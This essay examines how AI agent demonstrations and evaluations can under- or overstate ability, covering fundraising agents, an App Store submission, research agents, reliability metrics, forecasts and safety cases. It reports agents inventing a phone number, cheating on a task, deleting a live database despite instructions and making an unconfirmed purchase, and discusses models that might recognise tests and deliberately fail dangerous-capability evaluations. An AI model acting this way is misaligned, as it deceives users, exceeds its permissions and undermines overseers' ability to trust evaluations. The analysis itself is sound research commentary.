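The main reason was a change in the audience. In 2025, people could join the agents' chat, prompt them and help them, and these followers were the main source of donations. By 2026, AI Digest had closed the chat to people, and a fundraiser run by AI was less novel. The agents produced more than in 2025, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

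The rules may also have held the agents back. In 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to outsiders, most containing invented claims, and AI Digest responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited messages. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, mentions rules against contacting strangers during a recent fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, apparently the same one. A human fundraiser following those rules would probably raise less too.

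But the agents' poor judgement also caused some of the shortfall. Kozobarich observed that they put more effort into proving that the donation page was genuine than into reaching possible donors. According to Tekofsky, they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

To find out how much each cause mattered, AI Digest would have to run the 2026 agents with people in the chat, or the 2025 agents without them. Even then the comparison would be imperfect, because the public has now seen an AI fundraiser and won't be as curious as it was in 2025.

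### The Devin trial

In January 2025, the research company Answer.AI published an account of its month using Devin, a programming agent from Cognition. Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive.

Even twenty tasks leave a wide margin of error. If they were a random sample of the company's work, 3 successes would fit any true success rate from about 3% to 38%. Cognition sold Devin as a finished product, so customers could not keep the model and replace the scaffold. The trial was therefore a reasonable measure of what a customer got that month, but not of what the underlying model could do. A rerun today would not measure that either, because Cognition has since replaced the version Answer.AI tested.

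### Evaluations that aim for the best achievable result

Open-world evaluations can try to measure the best an agent can do, whereas the Devin trial measured typical performance. Kapoor and colleagues see value in measuring the best case because abilities that agents now show only under favourable conditions may soon be common, and businesses and governments need time to prepare.

They describe five typical features of these evaluations. The tasks take place in the real world, would take a person days or weeks, and are few in number. People may step in when the agent gets stuck, and evaluators judge the result mainly by reading the record of the run. An evaluation need not have all five features. Claude's Pokémon run counts, for example, although the game was a closed environment.

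Kapoor and colleagues also apply the label to Project Vend and AI Village, where the testers put much less effort into removing obstacles. So a result with this label is not necessarily close to a model's maximum performance.

### An app for the App Store

In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX, a project that regularly runs open-world evaluations. Its first agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers deliberately kept the programming easy because they were more interested in the submission process, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy, questionnaires and a review by Apple's staff.

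The team ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general scaffold that they left almost unchanged from its default state. They added a helper agent to check the work and had the main agent look for news from Apple every 5 minutes instead of every 30. Preparation took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees, mostly to give the agent full control of a virtual Mac and its own accounts. Two dry runs, which stopped before contacting Apple, exposed faults in the scaffold that the team fixed before the real attempt.

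The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish its privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but Kapoor and colleagues attribute only one intervention to the agent, which could not find login details they had already given it. The other four resulted from Apple's rules, such as a login step that blocks automated clicks, or from faults in the set-up, such as an OpenClaw crash.

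The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent began handing these checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

A casual demonstration of the same agent could easily have failed. Suppose a reporter had set a $100 limit. After the agent spent $25 on the app, the other $75 would have paid for about two hours of checking at $35 an hour, and the agent would have stopped more than nine days before Apple replied. Without a person to help, the run could also have ended at the login step or when OpenClaw crashed. Any of these failures would have led to a story that AI cannot publish an app, even though the agent had finished nearly all the work within an hour.

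A reporter who looked only at the App Store would have overrated the agent. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its listing includes a badly formatted screenshot. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one, which the researchers discovered only later, in the logs. They suggest that it may have avoided asking because, to get the best performance, they had told it that it would be judged on how often it needed help.

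The result still supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning. Someone trying to flood the App Store with apps has to do the eight hours of preparation only once, so the team told Apple about the experiment a month before publishing it.

### A failure that better conditions did not fix

The second CRUX experiment ended in failure, and it is more informative than most public failures because it includes a rerun of the same model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine learning papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

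Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw with a high reasoning setting. It had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The transcripts show why. The agents began with sensible ideas, dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments, and then wrote up negative results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

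Several common explanations for a failed demonstration do not account for this one. Before the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues had tried Opus 4.8 on the same two questions with reasoning switched off. Turning reasoning on improved the writing and the reading of earlier research, so the earlier trials had understated what the model could do, but the main weaknesses remained. The researchers had also changed the scaffold after the first attempts, for example by requiring a minimum period of exploration, and the agents still committed too early.

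They then gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It made better use of real data but had most of the same problems, including weak experiments and no new contribution. Unlike Opus, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. A shortage of tokens may therefore explain part of its failure, but not the two earlier ones.

Some doubts remain. A bug in OpenClaw forced the scaffold to restart one agent's session 14 times, and the agent lost some of its accumulated record each time. The other agent had only five restarts and did no better, which suggests that the bug was not decisive. All the agents had to hand in a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing, and this may have pushed them towards negative results. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues disclose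 that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control.

The experiment is strong evidence that these agents could not answer these two questions under good conditions, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that the frontier models of the time could not solve open-ended research questions that take weeks. The team tested two models and could not use Anthropic's strongest, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in this kind of research. The team plans further tests with newer models and better scaffolds.

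The researchers had asked twelve collaborators who study agents for a living to make predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

### When demonstrations overstate ability

Careful preparation can make a model look more capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues describe a project in which coding agents had to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both failed and found ways to cheat. Claude Code succeeded when it was rerun with a researcher guiding it, but the researcher may have done part of the task by supplying ideas that the agent lacked.

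A single success can also mislead, because people may publish successes more readily than failures. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time and 20 teams each try it once. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and readers may hear only about the successes. Kirgis and colleagues raise the same concern about AI-written research, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

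Other disputes concern what counts as success. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that Claude agents had built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, and passed a large share of the standard tests. But users complained that, as supplied, it failed on "hello world", traditionally a beginner's first program.

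A month earlier, the software company Cursor had set hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents to build a web browser. After a week they had written more than a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary use, and users reported that its welcome page froze. Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over both projects to unclear aims. The results were impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for days on a well-defined task, but they were much weaker evidence that agents can deliver reliable software.

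Agents can also build on human work that is easy to overlook. In another project from February 2026, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rewrite Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, for $1,100 in model fees. The new version was first announced as covering 94% of the original. Later analyses found security problems and showed that the agent had relied heavily on tests and infrastructure that people had already written. The same agent might do much worse on software without such tests.

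## Reliability in ordinary use, where failures count in full

A customer who buys an agent gets the model, scaffold and budget that come with it. If the agent files the wrong expense claim, it doesn't help the customer that an engineer with a better scaffold and twenty attempts could have got it right. Employers deciding how many people to hire, and economists estimating how much work AI will take over, also need to know what agents do under the conditions most users have. A failure under those conditions is a small sample of what they want to measure.

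### Successes that nobody can use

An agent that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (its pass@20). But a customer who cannot tell which attempts worked and picks one at random gets a good result only 10% of the time.

A second AI system can pick out the good attempts, but its mistakes matter a great deal when most attempts are bad. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and jewellery designs, and human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the evaluators with an AI judge. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge missed none of the good projects, about two in three of those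 it accepted were not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the crude 3D model that the picture was supposed to show.

Retrying doesn't help when the first attempt does lasting damage. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. If a tester reran either agent and it succeeded, that would show the model can do the task, but the first customer would still have lost the data or the money.

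### How the Princeton researchers measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics.

Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing each time it gets the same task. To measure it for outcomes, the researchers run each task several times, calculate the success rate p, and average this score over all tasks:

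outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

One metric scores a task 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. Other metrics compare, across runs, the actions the agent took, their order, and the time and money it spent.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The researchers make tools fail, change details such as date formats, and reword the instructions. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.75.

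To measure predictability, they ask the agent after each task how confident it is, then score its answers on three metrics. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. If an agent reports 70% confidence in every expense claim and gets 70% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which claims to check. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

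Safety here means only how often the agent broke a rule and how serious each violation was, as recorded by a language model that reads the transcripts. The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, the set of questions that Starace used to compare scaffolds, and on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests to an airline. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times and set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. They also wrote five rewordings of each task and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

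Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. Most coped well with failing tools, yet many did worse when the same request was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably and newer models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

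Part of the gap between accuracy and consistency comes from how the researchers define consistency. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on every task from 20% to 80%. Outcome consistency is 0.36 in both cases, although the chance of five successes in a row has risen from 0.03% to 33%. Rabanser and colleagues reasonably wanted a measure that does not simply follow accuracy, but a firm would much prefer the new model. Low consistency does show that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails many of its tasks, so the firm cannot sort its work into jobs the agent can do and jobs it can't. According to Princeton's online summary of the study, the gap between pass@k and pass^k, which does reflect accuracy, was also substantial for every model.

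The choice of scaffold may also have lowered reliability on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark. For GAIA they used a ReAct scaffold, the type that scored lowest on the harder questions for four of the five models in Starace's comparison. They acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results. Even the newest models in their study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than today's best.

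### Small errors over many steps

A small error rate per step becomes a large failure rate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.9% of steps right.

Under the same assumptions, the 99% agent succeeds half the time on 69-step tasks, but 90% of the time only on tasks of about ten steps. An employer who needs 90% reliability can therefore delegate tasks only about a seventh as long. The most commonly quoted time horizon, which is measured at 50% success, can make an agent seem much more useful than it is.

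An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes is much less likely to fail over many steps. If it repairs nine in ten errors, the rate of fatal errors falls from 1% to 0.1% a step, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs only half, success rises to 61%. Some steps, such as sending a payment, cannot be undone, so any error there is fatal. If five of the 100 steps are like this, the agent that repairs nine in ten of its other errors succeeds 86% of the time, and those five steps cause about a third of its remaining failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly adds recoverability to the properties that testers should measure in systems that act on the outside world.

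Agents already repair some kinds of error well. Failing tools had little effect in the Princeton tests, which suggests that an agent can usually work around a tool that returns an error message. An agent that misreads a fare gets no error message, and AISI notes that models are often confident when they are wrong, so the agent has less reason to recheck it.

The growth of time horizons also suggests that agents are making fewer errors, repairing more of them, or both. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's study of 12 models on 170 tasks, found that the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In the simple model above, doubling that length requires halving the rate of fatal errors.

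### Research tasks at OpenAI

The best current figures on unaided work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

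Nobody set up these tasks as a test, so the figures describe typical performance, but the users are very unusual. OpenAI's researchers know the agents well and can spend heavily on them. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices. The researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, they may have become better at choosing, so stronger models may explain only part of the rise.

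The scoring also adds uncertainty. For OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. In that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI has since changed its method, so readers should not combine the two sets of figures.

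The November figures allow a rough test of how errors compound. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would fall to 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, and March's 23% would fall to 5%. The actual rates, 35% and 13%, are clearly higher. This could be because agents repair their errors, or because researchers hand over only the long tasks that suit an agent. Some tasks may also be easy for an agent however long they take a person.

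### Software changes and freelance projects

A program can pass its tests and still be unusable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found this in an earlier model's work on open-source projects, even though METR had prepared the software environment so that the agent could start at once. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around this problem. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking whether a project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would accept the agent's change into the project.

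Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the agent receives a copy of the project and one reported problem, and works without help in an isolated environment. Graders then run tests the agent has not seen and apply criteria written by maintainers, which cover whether the change works, breaks anything else, and follows the project's conventions.

Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that when the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model on its hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition had released in October. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so the difference between them does not measure progress. The later score comes from the model's own developer, which knows how to run it better than most customers do. A rejected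 change may need only a small correction, so a score of 49.1% does not mean the rest of the work was worthless.

On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months later. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Three evaluators compare each piece of work with what a paid professional delivered and decide by majority vote. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluation, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

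These scores are closer to maximum performance than to typical performance. The Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding scaffold, with a tool for operating a desktop and more than 30 professional programs. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a high reasoning setting and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% reflects better set-ups as well as better models, because the earlier models had weaker scaffolds. A failure rate of about 84% even under these conditions is strong evidence that clients could not rely on these agents for such work at the time of the tests.

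Agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. So the arithmetic of compounding errors applies best to tasks made of similar steps, and is a poor guide to which kinds of job an agent can do.

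Even a perfect score on such benchmarks would leave part of a job untested. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can do a whole profession. An employee often has to find out what the client wants before there is a well-defined task to do.

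### What checking costs

A 46% success rate can be useful or useless, depending on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and a failed attempt has no value. Giving it to the agent first costs the time for checking, plus three hours whenever the agent fails. If s is the agent's success rate, this saves labour as long as

checking time < 3 × s hours

The limit on checking time is about 1 hour 23 minutes at a success rate of 46%, and 45 minutes at 25%. A programmer who can run tests in a minute gains a lot at either rate, but a lawyer who has to reread every source behind a contract may gain nothing.

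Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. They argue that coding assistants are widely used despite their imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. Without a reviewer, every error reaches the customer, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but too unreliable to replace a person.

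Readers can rarely tell from a headline about a failed demonstration whether the reporter was testing the agent as a replacement for a worker or as an aid to one. A reporter who leaves an agent alone with an expense claim is testing it as a replacement. If the agent fails, that is fair evidence against leaving such an agent unsupervised, even if it would save time for an accountant who checked every claim.

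### How long the best set-up takes to become ordinary

The conditions of ordinary use also improve. Developers can build additions that prove useful, such as a critic agent, into their products, and compute that only a laboratory can afford this year may be cheap in a few years. An ordinary user may then get results that today require an expert. Current failures are therefore weaker evidence of what agents will do later, but a firm that has to process its claims this month can't wait for those improvements.

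Scaffolds have already moved in this direction. Commercial scaffolds are now good enough that the Center for AI Safety uses them with only small changes, and CRUX's agent published its iPhone app using a general scaffold that the researchers had barely altered.

At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from about $7,000 to $23,000, which was still roughly ten times the median, compared with twelve times in August. Spending is only a rough guide to performance, since it also rises when people switch to more expensive models. Still, it seems that typical use can grow very fast without catching up with the heaviest use. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude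 did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

AI has spread quickly outside the laboratory, but its effects have come slowly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that about 53% of the population was using generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster uptake than the personal computer or the internet had. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey in which 78% of firms reported using AI. Their executives estimated that it had added only 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the past three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. These are executives' impressions, and the slow gains could reflect unreliable agents, slow reorganisation or both.

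Many people keep using old models, as academic researchers did with GPT-4o. AISI similarly warns that AI may be technically able to automate most mental work long before firms use it that way.

None of these figures measures the delay. Measuring it would require running the same tasks in the best available set-up and with a typical customer's default settings, then repeating the default runs every few months until they matched the original best-set-up results. The delay will probably be shortest in work like programming, where a scaffold can test several attempts and return the one that works. Cheaper compute should help least with payments, deletions and other actions that an agent cannot retry, because the agent can use the extra compute only for checking beforehand.

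## Forecasts and safety judgements built on failures

Forecasters often start from what agents fail at today and ask how soon that will change. If the tests understated the agents' ability, the forecast can start from too low a level, assume the wrong rate of improvement, or treat a failure as a lasting barrier. Safety testers can make the same mistakes with worse consequences, since a developer may release a model partly because it failed at dangerous tasks.

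### How an understated score delays a forecast

AISI's security tests supply the numbers for a worked example. The 80% time horizon of leading models was about 2 hours with the small token budget and about 14 hours with the large one, a sevenfold difference. From tests with the small budget, AISI estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. Suppose a forecaster starts from 2 hours when the true figure is 14. Growing from 2 hours to 14 takes log₂7, or about 2.8, doublings, so

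delay = 4.7 × log₂7 ≈ 13 months

When every model's horizon is understated by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic scale moves down but keeps its slope. The forecaster therefore gets the doubling time right, but every forecast date is about 13 months too late, whether the task takes a person a week or a year.

The understatement is larger for newer models, which gain more from extra tokens. Among models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with the large budget than with the small one. If the 4.7-month doubling time also held for that year, the horizon with the large budget doubled about every 2.9 months. The table shows how long a forecaster would expect to wait for agents to reach three task lengths.

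| Task length for a person | Forecast from the small budget | Level corrected | Level and rate corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 20 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| A working month (160 hours) | 30 months | 17 months | 10 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 47 months | 34 months | 21 months |

Correcting the level takes 13 months off every forecast. Correcting the rate takes less than 3 months off forecasts for week-long tasks but about a year off those for year-long tasks, so an error in the rate matters most in the longest-range forecasts.

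These dates illustrate the arithmetic but are poor predictions, because nearly all of AISI's tasks are shorter than a working day and one year of models is a short record from which to estimate a slope. The larger budget also costs more, so the 2-hour figure is the correct one to start from when estimating what agents will do for a few cents.

The estimated rate of progress can also be too high. Suppose a tester records a horizon of 1 hour for a model that could manage 4, and a year later, with a much better scaffold, records the full 8 hours for a newer model. The measured horizon has doubled three times in a year, but the actual horizon has doubled only once. A forecaster who extends the measured trend will expect progress far too soon.

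### A forecast with two levels of elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to deal with this problem by making one forecast for agents with little elicitation and another for agents with a lot. They worked in two steps. First, they fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time, using Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a model's rating into its expected score on a benchmark:

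score = σ(e × rating + f)

The constants e and f come from the models already tested. Pimpale and colleagues chose this method after comparing six on older results from 38 models, fitting each method to the earlier models and using it to predict the later ones. The chosen method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points. Another method's was slightly lower, at 8.2 points, but it needed benchmark results that many leading models lacked. Some of these trial forecasts covered only two months, so they are little guide to how the method performs over a year.

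The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models, all run in one simple scaffold with two command lines and a file editor. Each run stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The high-elicitation forecast therefore added results from public leaderboards, though nearly every one came from a different scaffold.

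| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is the expert level) | 0.73 | none |

Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with high elicitation and 22 months later, in January 2028, with low elicitation. The two forecasts were closer on Cybench, probably because far fewer people had tried to raise scores there. A small gap between ordinary and best results may therefore only mean that nobody has tried hard to improve the best results.

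Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, somewhat below the high forecast of 87%. The low forecast was too low by a wider margin. Claude Opus 4 had already reached about 67% in 2025 with just a command line, only several points below its score in a fuller scaffold. That scaffold differed from the one Pimpale and colleagues used, so the comparison is rough.

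The forecasters had expected the elicitation gap on this benchmark to stay at about 30 points, but it was much smaller for Opus 4. The most likely reason is that developers had begun training their models to work as coding agents, which would also explain why METR later gained nothing from specialised coding scaffolds. An elicitation gap measured on one generation of models does not reliably predict the gap for the next, even when the forecaster knows about the gap and allows for it.

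### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In an analysis of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI observed that papers on AI often open by saying progress has been fast, but few say how fast or whether anyone predicted it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts against events.

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd estimates that the advances they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

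| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

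Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic than most but still far too low. His median revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers thought extreme, was one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd himself had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

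Todd gives two reasons for his own errors other than failed demonstrations. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. On a benchmark where progress follows an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks like a rise from 10% to 12%. Reports of failure could encourage this second mistake, because an agent that fails 96 tasks out of 100 looks much like one that fails 98.

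He had also suspected a barrier in mathematics, thinking that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than having a new idea. This suspicion was reasonable and did not depend on having watched an agent fail.

Todd's scoring is good evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress over this period, but weaker evidence that they always will. Nearly all the misses depend on whether the faster trend would continue, so one unexpected turn can spoil dozens of forecasts at once. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The lack of such effects fits the slow spread of reliable agents into ordinary work.

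### Predictions that started from failures

Some forecasts and judgements cite particular failures, and their record is mixed. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers, took the failures it reported as a sign that the approaches of mid-2025 might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. According to Todd, those approaches (more training, reinforcement learning, more computation per task and better scaffolds) all kept producing gains, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. The paper's narrower finding has held up better, since models without tools still fail at very long chains of logical steps.

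In mid-2025, after its office shop, Project Vend, lost money, Anthropic predicted that better scaffolding could fix or reduce many of the agent's failures and that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon. The shop's later recovery supports the first prediction, although a newer model also contributed to it. The second prediction remains doubtful, given the losses of the agent-run shop in San Francisco.

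A prediction that a model would be unable to do something has also held up so far. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on leading projects lasting several weeks. It cited its own tests, in which the model sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and in an open-ended research task chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. In October, agents used by OpenAI's researchers still completed only 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours without help. The models and company were different, but agents that fail most one-day tasks can hardly be reliable over several weeks.

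METR's judgement was more likely to hold up because it was narrower. It covered one model, a stated length of project and a demanding standard of reliability, whereas the Apple paper's conclusion covered a whole class of models, including ones not yet built. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but this difference is to be expected, because a failure can be good evidence about the agent that failed and very weak evidence about its successors.

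### Arguments that a model is safe because it failed

Underestimating AI makes a forecast wrong, but it may also lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Before a release, developers test whether the model can do harmful things, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a weapon. If the model fails, they can argue that it is safe for now, whatever its intentions and whoever uses it. This argument needs an upper bound on what the model can do, so every weakness in the test makes the model look safer than it is.

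In an October 2025 review of an Anthropic safety report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low. METR thought the model could in theory be doing some misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, but it relied on the model's limited capabilities and on experience with earlier models to make up for that doubt.

A year later, the case for safety relied more on the models' limited capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well.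 They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it. The examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The agreement is therefore an informed opinion about Anthropic's evidence, formed without METR testing the models again.

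Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do harm without anyone noticing. The first limitation it acknowledges is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Test recognition matters especially here because a model with harmful aims would have a reason to fail a test of dangerous skills, and better tools and more tokens would then not reveal what it could do.

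When tests leave doubt, METR has also relied on the absence of public reports of serious incidents or new capabilities. In March, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, citing its own later tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

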